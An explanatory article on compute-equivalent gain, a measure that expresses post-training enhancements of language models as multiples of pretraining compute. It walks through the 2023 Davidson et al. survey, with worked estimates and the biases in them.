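# Compute-equivalent gain as a measure of post-training enhancements

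## Training compute, benchmarks and post-training enhancements

Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much a technique applied after the main part of an AI model's training improves the model. It expresses the improvement as a multiple of training compute. A gain of 5 means that, without the technique, the model would have needed five times as much training computation to reach the same test score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure under that name in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of such techniques, which they call post-training enhancements. The survey covers large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

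### Counting the computation

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, typically a word or fragment of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

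The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual way of estimating the total. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. With N parameters and D tokens, the training compute C is therefore

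C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024). For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters. The formula can't be used when the developer keeps the parameter or token counts secret, so Davidson and colleagues had to rely on an outside estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

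Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. It needs only the first of the two steps, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the largest Llama 3 model therefore takes around 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Pretraining that model used nearly fifty billion times as much.

A fixed budget of FLOP can be used to train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model four times its size. Chinchilla scored 67.5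 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

A model is compute-optimal when its training budget is split in the best way between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimising training error at a fixed training budget. Other groups have confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), but the best ratio changes with the quality of the data. The Llama Team's fit gave a ratio of about 41 tokens per parameter.

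Developers also deliberately depart from the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, because small models cost less to run. Training compute is therefore a slightly unreliable measure of capability, since a model like this uses more FLOP in training than the minimum needed to reach its score.

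### Why the axis is logarithmic

Researchers almost always plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step is a tenfold increase, partly because the range is so wide. The eight GPT-3 models tabulated in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) run from 2.25 × 10²⁰ to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest Llama 3 model used about 120 times as much compute as the largest of these, and the largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. On a linear axis, most of these models would overlap near zero.

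The returns to compute are also multiplicative. Pretraining reduces a quantity called the loss, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Kaplan and colleagues found that for well-allocated compute the loss falls as a power law with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and it takes another tenfold increase to get another factor of 0.89. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law with a floor, since some uncertainty about the next word is irreducible:

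L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. The loss above the floor falls along a nearly straight line on log-log axes. The slope differs between experimental set-ups, so the law is an empirical fit to a particular set-up.

Instead of the loss, papers often report its exponential, called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

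### How test scores rise with compute

Users care whether a model can solve equations or write a working program, and few care about loss as such. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

Benchmark scores plotted against training compute on a logarithmic scale form a stretched S. The curve starts flat because small models do no better than guessing, which on a four-option test means 25 per cent. With more compute the score rises, sometimes steeply, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling, since no model can score above 100 per cent.

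*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the broadest evidence for this shape. The study gathered scores for several thousand models released between 2022 and 2026 and, for each level of pretraining compute, estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed. An S-curve fitted these upper scores about as well as a more flexible curve did, and its predictions for later models were better calibrated. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the S-curve gives 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. But all the models used to fit that curve had been post-trained. Scores for models with only pretraining were less regular, and larger models more often scored below smaller ones. This makes CEG harder to estimate, because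 it requires a curve for models without the enhancement.

The figures below show training compute and benchmark scores for the Llama 3 family as an example. The compute figures for the two smaller models come from the 6ND formula, assuming 15 trillion tokens each. The scores are the Llama Team's, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | MATH | GPQA |
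|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 69.4 | 51.9 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 83.6 | 68.0 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 87.3 | 73.8 | 51.1 |

Meta's middle model used about nine times as much training compute as its smallest and scored 14 points higher on MMLU and 16 higher on MATH. The largest model used six times as much compute as the middle one and scored 4 points higher on MMLU and 6 higher on MATH. Some of this drop in gains is an artefact, because Meta trained the two smaller models far past the compute-optimal point and then used the largest model to improve them.

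Researchers disagree about how far such a curve can be trusted beyond the data. Before training its largest model, the Llama Team forecast its score on ARC Challenge, a science quiz, by extrapolating over four orders of magnitude, and the forecast was only slightly too low. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites several recent papers that document failures of such forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) partly reconciles these results by finding that scores become predictable above a certain scale, which differs between tasks, and only while the mix of training data stays the same. In its experiments, models trained on a single collection of web text kept improving on general questions but fell back towards chance on code and mathematics.

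### Techniques applied after pretraining

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after pretraining. The term is broader than "post-training", which usually means further training, because some enhancements don't change the model's parameters. The model without the enhancement is called the base model. Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five kinds, which overlap a good deal.

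Tool enhancements teach a model to use outside software. Toolformer, for instance, is a model of about 6 billion parameters that was fine-tuned, or trained further, to learn when to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other programs. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

Prompting enhancements change only the text that goes into the model. The simplest is to put a few solved examples before the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples or instructions lead the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps most with problems that take several steps. The longer answer takes more compute to generate, up to about ten times more by the survey's estimate.

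A scaffold is a program around a model that organises the model's steps, memory, tools and calls to copies of the model. AutoGPT, which drew much attention in 2023, had GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out in a loop.

The fourth kind generates several solutions and chooses among them. Majority voting selects the most common final answer. Best-of-n scores each of n attempts and submits the highest-scoring one. The scorer can be a verifier, a model fine-tuned to judge how likely a solution is to be correct. In one experiment in the survey, researchers trained a verifier on a language model's attempts at 7,500 school-style mathematics problems, then had it pick from 100 candidate solutions to each new problem.

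Data enhancements improve the data used for fine-tuning. Ordinary text-cleaning software tends to strip the symbols out of mathematical papers. Minerva's developers wrote a cleaning procedure that kept the symbols, then fine-tuned the model, which is designed for science and mathematics, on the cleaned text.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning became prominent after the survey. The model writes out chains of thought for problems whose answers a program can check, and the training rewards attempts that reach the correct answer, so the model gets better at reasoning at length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found an S-shaped curve here too. As the compute for this stage grows, the share of problems solved rises slowly, then sharply, and then levels off. The 6ND figure covers only pretraining, so it leaves this compute out.

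The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that AI improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in initial training.

### The need for a common unit

Suppose one technique adds ten points on MATH, another adds ten points on a multiple-choice knowledge quiz, and a third lowers perplexity by ten per cent. These gains cannot be ranked directly, which is roughly the problem Davidson and colleagues start from. Perplexity and test scores are different quantities. Even when both gains are in percentage points, ten points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another, or easy at a lower score and hard at a higher one, as the Llama 3 scores suggest.

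The three improvements can be converted into equivalent increases in training compute, because more compute tends to improve all three measures. For example, a 10% reduction in perplexity lowers the loss by 0.105. The power law of Kaplan and colleagues implies that this would take about 2.4 times the compute for a model with a loss of 2.5, and about 3 times for a model with a loss of 2.0. If the same calculation can be done for the two tests, all three techniques can be compared on one scale.

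Forecasters want such a scale to explain past progress and project it forward. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, forecasters had measured how fast compute and data were growing and how quickly algorithms were improving, but had paid little attention to gains made after pretraining. Forecasts that leave these gains out will tend to be too low. Some forecasters also want to include them in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms.

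Safety evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, but somebody may later connect it to a new tool or write a better scaffold for it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that such tests give only a lower bound on what the model could do. They recommend that evaluators apply the best enhancements available and also leave a safety buffer, so that restrictions begin before a model reaches the level that causes concern. The AI company Anthropic took a similar approach in its 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. Deciding how wide the buffer should be requires some estimate of how much later enhancements might add.

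Several proposals for regulating AI would identify the most capable models by the size of their training runs, which need so many specialised chips that an authority could plausibly track them. Fine-tuning for the surveyed enhancements typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and prompting needs no training. If a model fell just short of a compute threshold, an enhancement with a gain of ten on a dangerous task would make it perform that task as well as a model trained with nearly ten times the threshold compute. Its recorded training compute would hardly change.

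## How compute-equivalent gain is defined and where it came from

Davidson and colleagues define the gain for one enhancement, one benchmark and one amount of training compute. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model compute-optimally with training compute C, and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* that a model trained with the same compute C reaches with the enhancement.
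3. Estimate C′, the training compute an unenhanced model would need to reach p*, again assuming compute-optimal training.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The scores p and p* come from ordinary testing. C′ is harder to get, because it describes a model that usually nobody has trained.

The same definition fits in one formula. Let f be the baseline curve, so that f(C) is the score of an unenhanced model trained with compute C. Reading the curve backwards, from score to compute, gives the inverse function f⁻¹, and C′ is its value at the enhanced score:

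CEG = C′ / C = f⁻¹(p*) / C

The survey opens with an invented enhancement that has a gain of 5. To put numbers on this, suppose that unenhanced models score 40 per cent at 10²³ FLOP and gain 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute:

f(C) = 40 + 20 × log₁₀(C / 10²³)

Suppose also that the enhancement lifts the 10²³ FLOP model from 40 to 54 per cent. Setting f(C′) equal to 54 gives log₁₀(C′ / 10²³) = 0.7, so C′ is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP and the gain is about 5. On a benchmark where a tenfold increase in compute adds only 10 points, the same 14-point improvement would correspond to a gain of 10^1.4, or about 25. An enhancement that changes nothing has a gain of 1, and one that makes the model worse has a gain below 1.

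Compute-equivalent gain does not depend on the units of the score. If one researcher measures a model's loss and another its perplexity, both get the same figure for how much training compute an unenhanced model needs to match the enhanced one. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order leaves the gain unchanged.

### Earlier measures

Computer scientists have long compared algorithms by how much work they need to reach the same result. For example, one sorting method is more efficient than another if it sorts the same list in fewer operations. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this idea to networks that classify images. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of test images.

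The training compute for each later network was the number of operations per training image, multiplied by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes the network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it reached the same accuracy with 44 times less compute.

Hernandez and Brown used compute for much the same reasons as Davidson and colleagues. To show how raw scores can mislead, they point out that going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. The first improvement removes nearly all the remaining errors, while the second removes less than half.

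The 2020 measure is the compute saved in reaching a fixed, old score, while CEG is the extra compute needed to reach a new score. The two can differ if an improvement's value depends on scale. Hernandez and Brown also had the advantage that every network in their main comparison had been trained. Where training would cost too much, they suggested extrapolating scaling laws to estimate how much larger an older model would have to be to match a newer one. C′ has to be found in essentially the same way when no suitable model exists.

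Their figure of 44 is sensitive to the accuracy target. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured improvement would have been 30, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points in the target accounts for about a third of the result. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, objects that the answer depends on the benchmark and threshold chosen. Easy thresholds make progress look smaller, because early models can reach them with a modest amount of extra compute. CEG has the same weakness, because it is also a ratio taken from a curve at one particular score.

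Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) used compute as the measure of performance in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They studied programs that learn games by trial and error, whose scores often rise unevenly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. A curve of score against compute therefore has bends caused by the game's scoring rules.

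To get around this, they defined a player's "intrinsic performance" as the least training compute with which some model in a chosen family reaches the same average score. A family is a set of models trained in a uniform way but with different sizes and amounts of training compute. On a plot of intrinsic performance against training compute, the most efficient models in the family lie on a straight line by definition, and the quirks of the scoring disappear.

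CEG is a ratio of two such values. A compute-optimal base model has an intrinsic performance of C, since C is the least compute that reaches p. The enhanced model has an intrinsic performance of C′, measured against the unenhanced family:

CEG = f⁻¹(p*) / f⁻¹(p)

This works because Hilton and colleagues' definition also covers players from outside the family. The enhanced model counts as an outside player, and its performance is measured against the family of unenhanced models.

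Other work had already connected techniques applied after pretraining with training compute. In July 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson showed in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that developers can exchange inference compute for training compute without changing performance. Villalobos later wrote the December survey with three others. It covers a wider set of techniques, most of which add little inference compute.

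### What the definition assumes

A baseline curve describes one model family, whose models ideally share the same architecture, data and training method. The gain is therefore relative to that family, and the same prompt may have a different gain on another developer's models. When the enhanced and unenhanced models come from different families, the ratio also reflects differences unrelated to the enhancement. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem in two of their estimates. One compares Toolformer, which builds on GPT-J, with models from other families, including OpenAI's GPT-3. The other compares ChatGPT with Orca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that its developers fine-tuned on detailed answers from larger models.

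The definition also treats C as the least compute that could have produced the score p. Suppose f is the curve for compute-optimal models, but the base model used three times the minimum compute, perhaps because its developer trained it well past the compute-optimal point. An enhancement with no effect would then have a gain of one third, and one that should have a gain of 5 would come out at 1.7.

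Inefficient training of the larger, unenhanced model makes the estimated gain too high. Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, had too little training for its size, so its developers could have reached a higher score with the same compute. Davidson and colleagues accept that they overestimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting by comparing smaller PaLM models with this one. Their second estimate, from models that were probably better trained, was much lower, although it also used different tasks.

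The extra compute in C′ must be used to train on the same general pretraining mix. If a developer used it all to train on mathematics papers instead, the mathematics score would presumably rise faster and the enhancement would look less valuable. But fine-tuning on such papers is itself one of the surveyed enhancements, so allowing it in the baseline would partly cancel the gain being measured. When Hernandez and Brown imagined scaling up old models, they similarly allowed more compute, the parameters and data to go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

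The baseline curve also has to rise. If unenhanced models score 30 per cent however much compute is used to train them, no value of C′ gives the enhanced score of 50 per cent. If the curve rises very slowly, C′ exists but can be enormous, and the gain then mostly reflects how little pretraining helps on that benchmark.

### Later versions of the definition

Researchers have since applied the term to improvements in pretraining. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) credit the 2023 survey with the concept and restate it as a baseline model's compute divided by that of a more efficient model that performs equally well. They use it to compare training methods and architectures. From published translation results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The best earlier English-to-French model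 took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single number with a function of compute. They define the "CEG function" g so that a new training method with compute C / g(C) performs as well as an old method with compute C. They call the function's value at one chosen compute budget a "CEG multiplier". They note that the function may be undefined at some scores if one method stops improving.

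The gains in the 2023 survey are closer to multipliers, since each applies to a particular model size. Without the base model's size, a reader can't tell where on the curve a gain comes from, which matters unless the gain is the same at every size.

### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They chose techniques they considered broadly representative, usually relied on one paper per technique, and calculated each gain at the scale that paper used. The published data rarely allowed them to follow the four steps exactly. Often they could show only that a smaller enhanced model had beaten a larger unenhanced one, which gives a lower bound on the gain.

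Davidson and colleagues' main finding is that most of the gains exceed 5 and some exceed 20. Their shorter summary gives a typical range of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. The full results cover sixteen techniques or combinations of techniques, two of which have no estimate for lack of data. Eight of the other fourteen have gains above 20 on their most favourable benchmark.

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative in aggregate. Aggregating helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but some of the likely errors push the estimates upward. People who propose a technique may choose benchmarks that favor it, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models if the comparison is flattering, as Davidson and colleagues warn. Estimates that are only lower bounds, on the other hand, understate the gain.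 The survey is good evidence that techniques that need little compute can improve performance as much as a severalfold increase in pretraining compute on tasks that suit them, but it is weaker evidence about the size of a typical gain.

### Why costs have their own columns

Neither C nor C′ includes the compute that the enhancement itself uses. Davidson and colleagues therefore report each gain alongside the fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining compute, and the inference compute, as a multiple of its level before the enhancement. The table below gives some of their estimates. LATS is a scaffold that has a model explore a tree of many possible courses of action.

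| Technique | Gain | Fine-tuning cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier with 100 candidate solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
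| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and technology benchmarks; over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Orca | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

The fine-tuning usually took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. These estimates come from simple arithmetic. Toolformer, for example, was fine-tuned for 2,000 steps of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 260 million tokens in total. With 6 billion parameters, the 6ND formula gives roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10²² for pretraining. The main exception is fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, which took about 710,000 chip-hours, compared with 7.4 million for pretraining the original model.

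The compute needed for inference varies far more. Davidson and colleagues say it is often unchanged and sometimes about 100 times higher, though they estimate 200 times for the verifier. With the verifier, the model writes 100 solutions instead of one, and a second model of the same size reads each of them.

Including fine-tuning compute in the gain would change it little. Even if fine-tuning took 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining, adding it to the enhanced model's training compute would only reduce a gain of 5 to about 4.5. Inference compute, however, is used again for every answer, so the total depends on how much people use the model. One answer takes so little compute compared with pretraining that a hundredfold increase hardly matters to someone who wants to show once that a model can do a dangerous task, but it may rule the technique out for a company that answers millions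 of questions a day.

The inference multiple also depends on the baseline. The survey includes a later kind of verifier, trained on human judgements of each step in a solution and not just on whether the final answer was right. It lists the inference compute as unchanged because the baseline already generates many solutions and uses an ordinary verifier to choose between them. Neither column includes the human labour of labelling 800,000 steps for the new verifier, which at five seconds each would take more than 1,100 hours.

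### One benchmark and overall capability

A gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute. More pretraining tends to improve a model on a wide range of tasks, including those the enhancements target, while many enhancements help only in a narrow area. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not with history, so a developer offered either a calculator or five times the pretraining compute for free would normally take the compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore offer CEG as a rough guide to an enhancement's significance.

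Others who cite the survey can easily leave out this qualification. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes it as a review of 16 methods that generally need less than 1 per cent of pretraining compute and improve systems' capabilities about as much as five times more pretraining resources would. But two of the methods had no estimated gain, and the figure of 5 is a level that most of the others exceeded on selected benchmarks, not an average gain or a measure of general capabilities.

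## Lower bounds from pairs of published models

The unenhanced model that C′ describes usually doesn't exist, so Davidson and colleagues mostly look for pairs of existing models. They search a paper for a small model that, with the enhancement, beats a larger model without it, then divide the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. If the models belong to one family and their developer trained them well, the gain must be greater than that ratio.

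The invented example from the previous section, in which an enhancement lifts a 10²³ FLOP model from 40 to 54 per cent, shows why. Suppose the developer has published models at three of the four budgets below:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the enhancement | 40 | 49.5 | 54 | 60 |
| Score with the enhancement | 54 | – | – | – |
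| Published? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The enhanced model, at 54, beats the unenhanced model trained with three times its compute. Unenhanced scores rise from left to right, so an unenhanced model that scores 54 must lie further right, and the gain is above 3. The largest model scores more than 54, so the gain is also below 10. Writing C_S for the small model's compute and C_L for the large one's, the lower bound is:

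p* > f(C_L), so C′ > C_L, so CEG > C_L / C_S

The compute ratio is often easy to calculate. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so by the 6ND formula the ratio of compute between two sizes equals the ratio of their parameters. But the bound can take only a few values, which depend on the sizes the developer trained. The PaLM models in the survey have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so comparing a smaller model with the largest gives a ratio of about 9 or 67, and both numbers recur in the survey's results.

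### Three worked cases

The verifier estimate comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which tested GPT-3 models on GSM8K, a set of school-style math problems that take two to eight steps. The baseline model was fine-tuned on the training problems and gave one answer to each test problem, while the enhanced version used a verifier to choose among 100 answers. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

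Dividing 175 by 6 gives 29, and Cobbe and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. The survey's figure of 26 fits a small model with 6.7 billion parameters, a GPT-3 size that the survey lists elsewhere. The comparison isolates the verifier's effect fairly well, because both models were fine-tuned on the same problems and used the same calculator. Since the smaller model scored only slightly higher, C′ should be only a little above the larger model's compute. With small training sets, though, the verifier brought no benefit, so the comparison would have given no bound.

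DeepMind's AlphaCode writes programs for competition problems. It generates many candidates, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits ten of the rest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) counts a problem as solved if any of the ten passes the hidden tests. With 1,000 candidates per problem, a plain fine-tuned model with about 1 billion parameters solved 6.7 per cent. The survey compares this with 7.5 per cent for a 300-million-parameter model with all the enhancements. Five of these change the fine-tuning, and the sixth, clustering, groups candidates that behave alike so that the ten submissions differ. The two models saw different numbers of tokens, so the ratio needs both parameters and tokens:

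(1.1 × 10⁹ × 590 × 10⁹) / (284 × 10⁶ × 354 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5

Davidson and colleagues report a compute-equivalent gain of about 6. This estimate rests on the smaller model's lead of 0.8 percentage points, which is less than one problem in a validation set of 117. The scores are averages over repeated sampling, which removes most of the luck in drawing candidates, but a different set of 117 problems could still reverse the order. According to the survey, the smaller model also leads with 10,000, 100,000 and a million candidates, though on the same problems. The smaller model probably had only five of the six enhancements, because *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* leaves out clustering in that set of results unless it notes otherwise. This should matter little, since clustering made almost no difference to the larger model at 1,000 candidates.

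The largest of the three ratios comes from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). *WebGPT* fine-tuned GPT-3 models to search the web, follow links and quote passages before answering a question. It also trained a reward model on human preferences between answers and used it to choose the best of several attempts. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, the 760-million-parameter version with best-of-4 gave more true answers, and more answers that were both true and informative, than any plain GPT-3 model, including the one with 175 billion parameters. The ratio of parameters is 230, though the survey gives 220.

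The figure of 230 is much weaker evidence than the 26 for the verifier. It is the ratio of the sizes of the largest and smallest models in the test. Plain GPT-3's share of true and informative answers did not rise with model size, so beating the largest model is little evidence of how much compute an unenhanced model would need. Nakano and colleagues also used human judges to mark WebGPT's answers but an automated metric to mark GPT-3's. They did so because the metric closely matched human judgement for GPT-3 but had not been built for answers like WebGPT's.

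### Which pairs count

A paper may offer dozens of possible pairs, so Davidson and colleagues set rules for choosing among them. If a paper has several unenhanced baselines, they use the strongest. With a weak baseline, the measured gain would include improvements that were possible without the enhancement. For example, they compare the verifier trained on human judgements of each step with the best verifier trained only on final answers.

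Davidson and colleagues could not always find a strong baseline. One technique has a model generate programming puzzles and solutions, keeps the solutions that run correctly, and fine-tunes the model on them. The smallest model in that experiment improved more from this than from a 22-fold increase in compute. But the baseline had no fine-tuning for coding, and they say the improvement over a stronger baseline would be smaller.

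To estimate the gain from a single enhancement, they reject pairs in which the small model also has others. They therefore don't use the TruthfulQA result for web browsing, because WebGPT combined browsing with best-of-n. Instead, they use an experiment without best-of-n, in which training on eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing helped more than moving from 13 to 175 billion parameters. This gives a gain of about 13, although strictly it measures the value of extra demonstrations, since the baseline had already learned to browse from fewer.

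When a paper tests fine-tuning sets of several sizes, the analysis uses the largest, because it is more concerned with capable models. This favours the verifier, which helped only when it had plenty of training data. The analysis also excludes results marked by another language model, as well as benchmarks of fairness, alignment or safety, because these benchmarks are less closely related to capability.

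If the enhanced model scores slightly below the larger one, and the shortfall is small relative to how much scores vary across model sizes, Davidson and colleagues use the compute ratio as a rough point estimate. The ratio is then strictly an upper bound, because an unenhanced model would need less than the larger model's compute to match the enhanced score. The size of the error depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. On the hardest subset of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, accuracy rises about 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute, according to Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy*. A 3-point shortfall there would make the ratio too high by a factor of 10^(3/12), or about 1.8. If a paper has results for at least three unenhanced sizes, fitting a curve to them can avoid this error.

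Davidson and colleagues keep the highest ratio from the pairs that remain on each benchmark. This is sound if the ratios are reliable lower bounds on the same gain, because that gain must then exceed the highest of them. But different pairs may involve different small models. One surveyed technique gives a language model a database, where it looks up similar passages as it predicts the next token. On a collection of web text, a model with 172 million parameters and this database beat a plain model with 1.5 billion, and one with 425 million beat a plain model with 7.5 billion. The ratios are about 9 and 18, but the higher one applies only to the 425-million-parameter model. The smaller model's gain could be anywhere between 9 and 44. The upper figure is the ratio between its size and that of the largest plain model, which it evidently didn't beat.

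Choosing the maximum also favours large positive errors. If a small model beats a much larger one by luck, or because the larger one was badly trained, that pair gives the highest ratio and is selected. An error in the other direction usually lowers a pair's ratio, so the pair is discarded. The more pairs a paper offers, the stronger this upward bias is likely to be.

### Models from different families

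When no pair shares an architecture and training method, the procedure allows the closest available match. Orca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues used the ratio of the two models' compute as a point estimate.

Orca's compute is easy to calculate, at about 8 × 10²² FLOP, but OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's. Davidson and colleagues assumed that it was more than GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and less than 2 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the outside estimate for GPT-4. This puts the ratio of ChatGPT's compute to Orca's between 4 and 24, and they took the geometric midpoint, about 10, as Orca's gain. The range covers only the uncertainty about compute.

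Differences between the model families add more error. LLaMA and ChatGPT had different architectures and training data, and a newer family typically performs better with the same compute. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that recent models such as Phi-4 outperform older ones trained with equal compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 60-fold a year. That estimate relies partly on subjective weights, but even a tenth of the rate would make a model from a family one year newer look six times more efficient before any enhancement. The estimated gain is therefore too high if the enhanced model comes from the newer family and too low if it comes from the older one.

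ChatGPT is also an odd choice for the unenhanced model, because OpenAI had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions. This lowers the estimate, since an untuned model would probably have needed more compute to match Orca. Nobody has measured how much these errors cancel out.

Secrecy about commercial models has made pairing harder since the survey. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* pairs models trained to reason at length with versions that lack this training, but some of the pairs are guesses. For example, it treats OpenAI's o3 as an enhanced GPT-4o, though it acknowledges that o3 may well be based on the later GPT-4.1. If so, some of the gain attributed to reasoning comes from the better base model. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models.

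### Too little or too much training

Two models from the same family can still give a misleading ratio if they weren't trained compute-optimally. Suppose the large model used k_L times the minimum compute needed for its score, and the small one, before the enhancement, used k_S times the minimum for its own. If the enhancement would help an efficiently trained small model just as much, the corrected bound is:

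CEG > (C_L / C_S) × (k_S / k_L)

An overtrained small model, one trained on far more tokens than is optimal for its compute, therefore lowers the estimated gain. An undertrained large model, one trained on too few tokens for its size, raises it, as the largest PaLM model did for chain-of-thought prompting.

The GPT-3 models behind the verifier estimate have the same flaw. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than 2 tokens per parameter for the 175-billion-parameter model and about 45 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. At Chinchilla's recommended ratio of 20, OpenAI could have used the larger model's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That model would probably have solved more of the GSM8K problems than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The small model with the verifier beat the 175-billion-parameter model only slightly, so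 it might well have lost to the better-trained one, and the lower bound of 26 would then no longer hold. The small model's ratio was also off, but much closer to 20, so the flaw probably inflates the estimated gain overall.

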